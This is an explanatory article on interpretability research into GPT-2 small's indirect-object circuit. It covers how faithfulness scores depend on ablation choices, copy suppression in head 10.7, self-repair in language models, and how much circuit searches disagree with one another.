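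Something else must therefore determine where the name movers attend. Wang and colleagues found the four S-Inhibition heads by path patching into the name movers' queries. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The signal from these heads could mean "avoid the name John" or "avoid the name in that position". To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' activations from altered sentences. Some, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", kept the same subject but moved the first "John" to the other position. Others kept the positions but replaced the names with random ones.

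| Average logit gap | Position signal unchanged | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name signal unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Name signal random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Name signal reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, but position matters more. Reversing the position signal is enough to make the model prefer "John", while reversing the name signal only halves the gap.

The duplicate token and induction heads appear to supply the position signal. Patching them from sentences with altered positions had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition heads, while changing the names but not the positions had less than 8%. The evidence for how they produce the signal is weaker. Wang and colleagues skipped some checks of these heads' weights for lack of time. Other researchers had described induction heads as predicting the next word in a repeated sequence, and the paper doesn't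 investigate how these heads come to signal position here.

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find the backup name movers. They had removed all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any, and the gap fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They counted the eight of these heads with the largest effects as backups, using a cutoff they call arbitrary, and only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. They guess that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing. They didn't test this guess, which is a claim about selected function.

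Another method has since found some of the same classes. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features. It found features that correspond to the name movers, S-Inhibition heads, induction heads and previous token heads. Researchers still use the published roles as a reference. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) tests a new measure on this circuit partly because the roles were already settled.

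### Two figures of 87%

With everything outside the circuit ablated, the gap between the logits was 87% of the full model's. This 87% is the circuit's faithfulness score, which later papers often cite.

A circuit is complete if it and the full model react alike when the same heads are removed. They did when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when the researchers used a search to pick heads one at a time, making the reactions differ as much as possible, the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. For some sets of heads, then, the circuit is a very poor guide to how the model reacts.

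In the minimality test, removing any one head made a difference once certain other heads had been removed, though for some heads the difference was only about 1% of the original gap.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backups, the negative heads and three heads with blurrier attention patterns. It was about as faithful as the full circuit. It did worse than the full circuit when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but the two did about equally badly in the worst-case search. Only the milder completeness tests therefore support including the other 13 heads.

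### How the score depends on the ablation

The faithfulness score also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier works and found that no two used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure for this circuit.

Wang and colleagues described a circuit made of particular connections, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores rose substantially. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with particular connections at particular words, had a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. The scores fell when they used activations from a single other sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every word. *Sparse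 Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also reports a score above 100%, with a gap of 4.11 for the circuit and 3.55 for the model.

The circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the gaps before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, while Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by calculating the percentages first. Scores for single sentences also varied widely, so an average near 100% can hide large errors in both directions.

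Some of these choices have no right answer, because they change what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so its algorithm is known. It calculates the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its connections carries nothing useful except each character's position. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input doesn't hurt performance, because the positions are the same, so by this test the connection isn't part of the circuit. Replacing it with zeros destroys the positions, so the connection then counts as part of the circuit. Similarly, an ablation that preserves the information that a name comes next can't reveal what makes GPT-2 small output a name at all.

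### Three strict tests and two looser ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests with a pass or a fail:

- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the reverse. They allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
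- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied the tests to six published circuits, two of them from compiled transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of x's (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a list (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
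| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next argument in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Naming the indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These failures don't necessarily make the circuit a bad explanation. A circuit whose gap was 1% smaller than the model's on every sentence would lose every comparison and fail the equivalence test, though few people would call it a bad explanation. The minimality result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because they tested heads and Shi and colleagues tested connections. About 20% of the connections could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Passing either of the first two tests is also limited evidence, since a circuit passes if the data fail to show a difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss a real one.

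They also ran less strict tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. Wang and colleagues had clearly found a real circuit, even if its boundaries are wrong.

### Kisses and necklaces

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks for the worst cases, because an average over sentences can't show which ones a circuit gets wrong. It pairs each of 1,000 task sentences with each of 1,000 sentences that supply replacement activations, and compares the circuit's output with the model's for all million pairs. It measures the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

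The KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's averaged 5.15 for the indirect-object circuit, with a maximum of 14.64. For the later-year circuit, it averaged 2.09, with a maximum of 5.31. Many of the worst indirect-object cases involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit.

This test demands more of the circuit than Wang and colleagues claimed for it. KL divergence covers every word the model might output, whereas they compared only two names. The replacement activations could also come from a sentence with a different object and place, whereas in the original dataset both sentences shared these. A circuit could therefore have a high KL divergence and still choose the right name. But if the circuit also fails on the romantic cases under a narrower test, the list of heads is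 missing something that an average score would not have revealed.

### A circuit that does too well

Wang and colleagues used their account to design sentences that should confuse the model. If the model discards repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should make it choose the wrong name more often. When an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" came just before John gave the gift, the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding an extra "John" instead did not make the model less accurate.

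This prediction succeeded. But when both names were repeated, the model still chose correctly most of the time, although the algorithm should have no way to choose between them. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the circuit itself did better than the model on similar sentences.

| Average logit gap | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
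|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sentence | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| One extra "Mary" | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Two extra "Marys" | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The circuit gets the right answer because of how it is tested. In the original sentences only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes connections into the duplicate token heads from the second "John" and from no other name. To run the circuit, the researchers ablate all other connections, which removes the second "Mary" from those heads' input. The S-Inhibition heads then receive a signal about "John" alone, so the researchers' choice of connections has in effect supplied the answer. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

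Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits for the altered sentences. The circuits they found had the same 26 heads, with 10 more connections when the sentence had one extra "Mary" and 20 more when it had two. These circuits reproduced 77% and 79% of the model's gap, respectively.

The list of heads therefore carried over to the new sentences better than the description of their roles did. The name "S-Inhibition" implies that the heads suppress the subject, but in the original sentences the subject is always the repeated name, so no experiment on those sentences could show whether the heads suppress the subject or any repeated name. In the new sentences both names are repeated, and the heads respond to both. Nainani and colleagues call them simply inhibition heads. How the model then favours "Mary" is only partly clear. It does better when "Mary" comes first in the sentence, and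 head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first, but the researchers leave the details to later work.

### One circuit or two?

The order of the names matters in the standard sentences too. Miller and colleagues found the original circuit consistently more faithful when "John" came first. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, the circuits for the two orders differ in some of their features.

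In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence. Their method starts from a head that attends to a particular word and removes the largest contributions from earlier components, one at a time, until the head no longer attends there. It then does the same for those components. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each order of the names, and the wording of the sentence made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by wording instead.

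Name mover 9.9 is in both of GPT-2 small's groups, but it receives very different signals in each. When "John" comes first, four heads mark "Mary" with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". That label wouldn't fit when "Mary" comes first, and the labels there describe vaguer cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues call the labels suggestive. A language model wrote them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether their label was meaningful.

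They conclude that the two orders use different mechanisms, but both could use one mechanism that carries a variable with two values. The position signal that Wang and colleagues found should steer head 9.9's attention away from the first name in one order and the second name in the other, so the head's input should change with the order. That could explain the contrast at 9.9, but it may not explain the differences in other components.

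In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for a copying task using common and rare words. The circuits had different connections, but each worked on the others' inputs. A similar test in GPT-2 small would be to run the circuit for one name order on sentences with the other order. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because the same heads and connections can carry different signals.

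### Changing the answer through an inactive path

The position signal is a natural target for distributed alignment search because a single direction in the activations might encode it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) warns that patching one direction can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

Their point is easiest to see in a network with one input x, three hidden values (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). The output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. Only the third hidden value contributes to the output. The first is disconnected because its output weight is zero, and the second is dormant because it is always zero.

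Patching along a direction v replaces only the part of the hidden values h that lies along v with the corresponding part of h′, the hidden values for another input x′:

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+\frac{v\cdot(h'-h)}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

If v is (1, 1, 0), this gives

$$\left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\;\frac{x'-x}{2},\;x\right)$$

and the output is 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, for example, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. The patch has changed the answer completely without touching the only value that normally determines it. The disconnected value supplies the information about x′, and the patch pushes that information into the dormant value, which the output does read.

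Patching along (0, 0, 1), the direction the network uses, also gives x′, so a search for the best-scoring direction could return either this or (1, 1, 0). Removing the disconnected first value from (1, 1, 0) and patching again exposes the problem, because the remaining direction, (0, 1, 0), has no effect.

But identifying what is disconnected is harder than it looks. The output also doesn't change when the second value rises by 1 and the third falls by 2. Removing every component of (1, 1, 0) that doesn't affect the output leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1), and patching along that direction gives x′ again.

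Makelov and colleagues report an illusion of this kind for a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. But they also describe a case on the same task where the method succeeds, because the earlier circuit analysis indicates where the information should be.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, who had developed distributed alignment search, argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition. They attribute the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

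The two sides agree on the arithmetic of the small network. They disagree about how often a search in a real model finds such directions, and whether a direction that works through a dormant path is a wrong explanation or just an unexpected one. The second disagreement depends partly on what an explanation is for. A patch along (1, 1, 0) controls the output as well as one along (0, 0, 1), but it doesn't show how the network computes its answer on ordinary inputs, where the second value never changes.

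## Attention heads that lower the probability of the right answer

Two of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the right answer, "Mary", and lower its logit. It is odd that training produced these heads, because training is supposed to make the model's outputs less wrong.

Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge by making the model less confident. A language model's loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. Suppose a model gives its top prediction a probability of 99% but is right only 90% of the time, and when it is wrong, the true next word always has the rest of the probability. Its average loss is 0.47. A head that cut the 99% to 90% would reduce the average loss to 0.33, even though it would lower the right answer's probability nine times out of ten.

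Head 10.7 might do something other than hedge. It might be an anti-induction head, a type researchers had already found, which looks for a repeating sequence and lowers the probability of the word that came next the first time. It might instead suppress any word already in the text, or do nothing systematic outside this task. Sentences about Mary and John can't distinguish these possibilities, but they do predict different behavior on ordinary text. A hedging head should act on overconfident predictions of any word, including words that haven't appeared yet, while an anti-induction head should act only when a sequence repeats.

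### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web text that GPT-2 was trained on. They propose that the head works in three steps, which they illustrate with the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Components in earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, in this case "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of "love".
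3. The head lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The same steps explain why head 10.7 lowers the probability of the right name in the indirect-object task. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so head 10.7 lowers its probability. Lowering predicted copies can help in ordinary text, where many of them are wrong, but it hurts in this task because the right answer is always a copy.

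To see whether this happens in practice, researchers looked at the 5% of predictions the head affected most, which accounted for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of a sample of these, a word from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, among the two words the head attended to most, and among the ten words whose probability it lowered most.

They also examined the head's weights, which don't depend on a choice of sentences. For 84.70% of the words in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a word, that word's own logit is among the ten that fall most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". They also used the weights to check which earlier word the head attends to when the model is about to predict a given word. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best match was the same word.

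A head that simply looked for similar words might also produce the second result, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read words in and to score them at the output. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test, replacing the representation of a word about to be predicted with that of a word that had just been read. The head matched these much less well, so it does seem to respond to predictions.

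Anti-induction is a special case of copy suppression. Of the heads examined, head 10.7 had both the strongest anti-induction effect on repeated sequences of random words and the strongest suppressing effect on names. Copy suppression predicts both effects, because induction heads also predict words that are already in the text. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) discusses a similar case, in which the model has to choose between repeating a false statement from the prompt and recalling the fact. Earlier researchers had proposed that certain heads favour the fact by suppressing the false statement. If those heads suppress copying in general, they should also suppress a true statement in the prompt. The paper suggests that head 10.7 has this more general role and that such heads have only a limited ability to single out falsehoods.

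### What the 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 76.9% of head 10.7's effect. They measured this with an ablation that removed everything the head does except copy suppression. For each word the head attends to, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that word's logit. They also kept the contributions of only the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages.

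They then used KL divergence to measure how far this changed the model's output probabilities on OpenWebText, and compared it with removing the head's direct effect on the output completely:

$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{\text{average KL divergence when only copy suppression is kept}}{\text{average KL divergence when the whole direct effect is removed}}$$

Removing everything the head does except copy suppression does 23.1% as much damage as removing the whole head. This figure is an average over ordinary text, so it applies far more broadly than a result about 15 sentence templates. It leaves out the head's effects through later components, but most of the head's effect on the loss is direct.

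However, the figure depends on the measure. Copy suppression explains 82% of the effect if one uses the average change in loss instead of KL divergence, but only 45% if one ignores whether each change is an increase or a decrease. The gap is large because the head makes almost as many predictions worse as better, and those changes cancel in the first calculation but not in the second.

A sensible baseline for head 10.7's score is above zero. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same restrictions to other heads in the last three layers, many also scored above 50%, including heads that nobody would call copy suppressors, though head 10.7 still scored highest.

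The ablation also doesn't predict how strongly the head will attend to earlier words. It selects which of them may contribute and takes the head's attention to them as given. When the researchers calculated the attention using only the words being predicted, they recovered 25% of the effect. Including related words (such as "prison" when the text contains "prisons") and fitting two extra numbers for every word in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. So they have good evidence about what the head does to a word it attends to, but weaker evidence about what makes it attend. They acknowledge that they can't say precisely when, or how much, the head will suppress a word.

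### How 3 logits can look like 1

Copy suppression is also relevant to the backup name movers, which took over when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

Self-repair makes two measures of a component's importance give different results. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the right answer. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the component and let everything after it respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the change in the logit and the change in the component's direct effect.

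Suppose a component adds 3 to the right answer's logit. The table shows two ways that ablating it could reduce the logit by only 1.

| Contribution to the logit | With a suppressor: normal | With a suppressor: ablated | With a backup: normal | With a backup: ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component being tested | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Later component | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Everything else | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
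| **Total** | **6** | **5** | **8** | **7** |

In both cases the logit changes by −1 and the direct effect changes by −3, so self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2. A researcher who saw only the ablation result would conclude that the component contributes 1 to the logit.

Whether that conclusion is wrong depends on whether the later component is a suppressor or a backup. A suppressor cancels 2 of the earlier component's 3 logits even when nothing is ablated, so 1 is a fair estimate of the earlier component's net contribution. With a backup, all 3 logits reach the output in normal use, and the estimate of 1 applies only to the ablated network. Ablation gives the same result in both cases, so researchers have to look at what the later component was doing before the ablation.

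GPT-2 small has both negative heads and backup heads. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation, because they had less to suppress. Backup heads contributed another part by starting to copy the name. The weights are consistent with this. When a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less, so ablating the name movers reverses both effects. But the backup heads hardly changed when the researchers removed only the part of the name movers' output that predicts the name, so they must respond to something else in that output, which the researchers didn't identify. Even the negative heads got only about half of their signal from the predicted name.

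### The Hydra effect

GPT-2 small might have been a special case because it is small and was trained with dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected of causing the backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole layers of attention heads by replacing their activations with activations from other prompts.

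"The Hydra Effect" found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than its direct effect suggested. The researchers had expected at least as much damage, since ablation could also disrupt later layers. But later layers sometimes compensated. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for instance, layer 20 contributed more. They named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers also compensated. They normally lowered the score of the model's top prediction, and they lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that prediction was ablated.

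For layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, close to the 2 out of 3 in the table. The share from each response changed with depth. When the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers lowering the logit less than before. Much of what looks like replacement in this model is therefore a reduction in suppression.

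McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair doesn't require dropout. They say this disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout could still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2 small.

Rushing and Nanda then ablated individual heads instead of whole layers, and used general text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and very uneven. The model could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one word and not at all on the next, and sometimes it did better without the head.

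Part of the repair came from LayerNorm, a step researchers usually ignore, in which a transformer divides its final activations by their overall size before calculating the logits. Ablating a head often makes that size smaller, so everything that remains is scaled up. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15 and a head supplies 0.5 of it. If ablating the head scales up the remaining 14.5 by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79, a fall of only 0.21, even though no other component has changed its behavior. In the heads the researchers measured, this made up for roughly 30% of the direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough indication. The choice of ablation matters here as well, because replacing a head's output with zeros changes the overall size more than replacing it with another realistic output.

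A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so researchers looking for circuits can underestimate the importance of these components by half or more and still rank them near the top. The risk of missing a component is greater when its importance is borderline, or when the repair is nearly complete for the task being studied.

### Is compensation what the heads are for?

A head that makes up for a damaged one does not necessarily exist to do so. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally, but changed their minds partly because LayerNorm's share of the repair is plainly a side effect of arithmetic.

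It would be strange for training to select for repair, since nobody ablates heads when a model is in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might occasionally break a component, so a network with backups would learn better, but they present this as conjecture. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds some compensation when a model is compressed by storing its weights less precisely, a kind of damage that does happen in practice. But compression comes after training, so a benefit there can't explain why the heads formed.

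The negative heads don't need such an explanation. Head 10.7 lowers the model's average loss on ordinary text when every other head is intact, which is enough to explain why it survives training. It compensates because it works by suppressing predicted copies, so it has nothing to suppress once the component that predicts the copy is removed.

The backup heads are a harder case, but they may not be backups either. Rushing and Nanda observed them copying names in general text with nothing ablated. They suggest that many layers can each improve the current prediction, and that a later head doesn't do a task if an earlier one has already done it. On this view, the later head does the task when the earlier one is ablated. They also give evidence that this doesn't apply everywhere, since the model doesn't seem to compensate when induction heads or previous token heads are ablated.

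*Every Ablation Is a Dose* makes a stronger claim, that all such compensation is an influence already present before the ablation. Its experiments use four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the effect. Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, the researchers varied its strength λ, where 1 is normal, −1 is the value for the opposite verdict and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later component r contributed to the right verdict:

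$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here own is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to it. The researchers found that contributions followed straight lines, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only in an emergency would stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 later components they could test, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning the component contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could test fitted a line, all with negative slopes.

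This is good evidence against an emergency switch, but suppressors and backups still differ. If λ is 0 after the ablation, the suppressor in the table has own = 0 and γ = −2, while the backup has own = 2 and γ = −2. Both follow straight lines with the same slope, but only the suppressor lowers the probability of the right answer in normal use. The paper shows that some of its 81 components oppose the right verdict before any intervention, including one neuron in each of the four models. The components were selected because their weights linked them to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

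If the amount of repair depends on how much signal is removed, that could also explain some of the unevenness in repair that Rushing and Nanda found, because setting a neuron to zero, or to its average, removes a different amount of signal on each prompt.

### Opposition in larger models

McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in the Pythia models, but didn't work out their mechanism. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) extends the search to Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters by calculating suppression scores from the models' weights. A high score shows only the last of the three steps, which is what a head would do to a word if it attended to that word.

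In larger models, copy suppression seems to account for a smaller part of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from other components contributing more, and the rest came from weakened copy suppression and normalisation. With twenty or more heads ablated, the other components supplied at least twice as much as copy suppression did. Some of those components may be suppressors of another kind, so repair could still come from components that stop opposing the right answer, but heads like 10.7 can't be its main source in GPT-2 XL.

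Opposition between components is common even when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the activations in seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. On a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later, so training produced it. It can't be the same thing as copy suppression, because GPT-2 has copy suppression but doesn't show this pattern.

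*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablating a block in a vision model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the content of the block's output, not on the size of the disturbance, which is a further reason to think that compensation depends on particular signals.

### What training shows about the purpose

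Copy suppression describes what head 10.7 does, so it doesn't rule out hedging as the reason training produced the head. McDougall and colleagues list three possible reasons. The head might reduce overconfidence, correct crude copying by earlier heads, or offset the tendency of models that use the same matrix to read and score words to predict that the current word will come again.

The third explanation can't fully account for copy suppression, because the Pythia models use separate matrices and still show some of it. Some evidence supports the first: removing head 10.7's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues warn that this could be incidental, and results from small transformers trained to sort lists give some support to this warning. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), a copy-suppressing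 head made the model slightly more confident. It ran in parallel with the copying head and couldn't read its output, so it couldn't have been correcting that head's mistakes as they happened.

To test the second reason, McDougall and colleagues proposed checking whether negative heads form at the same point in training as copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) provides evidence of this kind from saved stages of Pythia's training. Early on, the models prefer the wrong name for a period. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 32% of the time, although its predictions of general text were steadily improving.

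Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the problem to heads that copy the repeated name. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages improved the early model's preference for the right name, and changing the name the heads read changed the name they promoted. The head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model was hardly active in the early model, giving that name less than 1% of its attention. Putting the finished head's weights into the early model produced 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement in the gap between the two names' logits, depending on model size.

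Copying developed before suppression, as one would expect if suppression formed to correct crude copying. The early 160-million-parameter model gave the wrong name an average probability of only 2.4% on these sentences, so extreme confidence doesn't seem to have been the problem. The head in Pythia lowers the wrong name, whereas head 10.7 lowers the right one. Copy suppression could produce both effects, because it lowers whichever name the earlier heads promote. A head that simply lowered repeated names would also fit the Pythia results, but it wouldn't lower "Mary".

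## Different circuits found for the same task in the same model

One team found the 26-head circuit for naming the indirect object, using one set of choices about how to ablate, what to measure and where to stop. Programs can now search for circuits automatically, so it is easy to repeat a search with other choices. Repeated searches often find different circuits for the same task in the same model. The model may have several mechanisms for the task, one mechanism may be described by several circuits, or some of the searches may have failed.

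These programs choose among a model's edges, which are the connections between its components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each attention head's query, key and value count as separate inputs. To compare two circuits, researchers usually divide the number of edges found in both by the number found in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 50 in common, have an overlap of 50/150, or 33%.

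### Thousands of analyses of one model

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, treats this as an auditing problem. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, which according to Mahale must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". A provider might use a circuit to help describe that logic. Mahale argues that such a filing is worth something only if a second competent analyst, with the same model and tool, would file something compatible.

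Mahale varied seven choices on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small: the objective that guides the search, the ablation method, the source of the replacement activations, the score, the rule for choosing a circuit's size, the prompt wording, and the random seed that picks the prompts. Every option came from published software. One of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the size rule in 8,279 of these. In the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a short claim about which layers contribute most and how widely the contributions are spread, such as "early layers, distributed" or "late layers, sparse".

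The flip rate is the probability that two different analyses produce different claims:

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that produced claim c. If five of ten analyses produce one claim, three produce a second and two produce a third, then 20 + 6 + 2 = 28 of the 90 ordered pairs agree, so F = 1 − 28/90 ≈ 0.69.

For the 7,561 analyses, the flip rate was 73.2%. The commonest claim, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of them, and the next, "late layers, sparse", for 28.5%. These two claims contradict each other. Mahale proposes that a claim should be fit to file only if a large enough share of defensible analyses produce it, and even the loosest version of the rule requires 80%. (The rule is Mahale's own, and the wording quoted from the Act doesn't mention circuits.)

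The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges. Differences in size explain part of this low overlap. A third of the circuits had 10 edges, the smallest size, and 27% had 10,000, the largest, so about 18% of all pairs contain one of each. Such a pair can overlap by at most 0.1%, even if the large circuit contains every edge of the small one.

Mahale therefore looked for ways to make the analyses agree. Using the same score in every analysis helped more than fixing any other single choice, but the flip rate was still 59.4%. It fell to 27.1% when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the claim, so that analysts could disagree only about whether the work happens in early, middle or late layers. Random circuits of the same sizes had a higher flip rate, 38.2%, so the searches do find something real.

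The 27.1% averages over large and small circuits, which behaved very differently. Circuits with 5,000 or more edges always produced the same claim, but so did random circuits of that size, because they touch every component in the model. Their agreement is therefore not evidence about how the model works. Circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer disagreed between 34% and 58% of the time, but many of the small ones hardly do the task. Accuracy rose with size from 51% to 95%, and guessing between the two names would give 50%. A careful analyst would reject a circuit with near-chance accuracy before filing anything, so 73.2% probably overstates how much careful analysts would disagree.

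### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits with ACDC, a program that goes through the edges one at a time and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the model's output. They kept the search settings fixed for each model and varied the words in the prompts. In their copying task, the model sees five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and it should continue with the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a control set that mixed the bands. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

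Circuits found for different word-frequency bands overlapped by 76% on average in the smallest model and 37% in the largest. Circuits from two searches on the same band overlapped by only 1 to 3 percentage points more than that, so most of the variation has nothing to do with word frequency. The low overlap in the largest model is therefore not good evidence that it handles rare and common words with different mechanisms.

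The researchers then tested whether the remaining differences mattered by adding the edges found for only one band to the edges common to all five conditions. If the extra edges were specialised, they should have improved accuracy mainly on their own band, but they improved it 81% to 97% as much on other bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term phantom specialization for circuits that look specialised but don't work that way.

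In the four models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges found in all five recovered much less, only 14% in the largest model. A majority vote among circuits is therefore a better way to identify the edges the model uses for the task than their intersection, because a single search that happens to miss a useful edge removes it from the intersection.

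A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results for transfer and for the majority core. Circuits for rare words were consistently larger than those for common words in the copying task, but not in this experiment.

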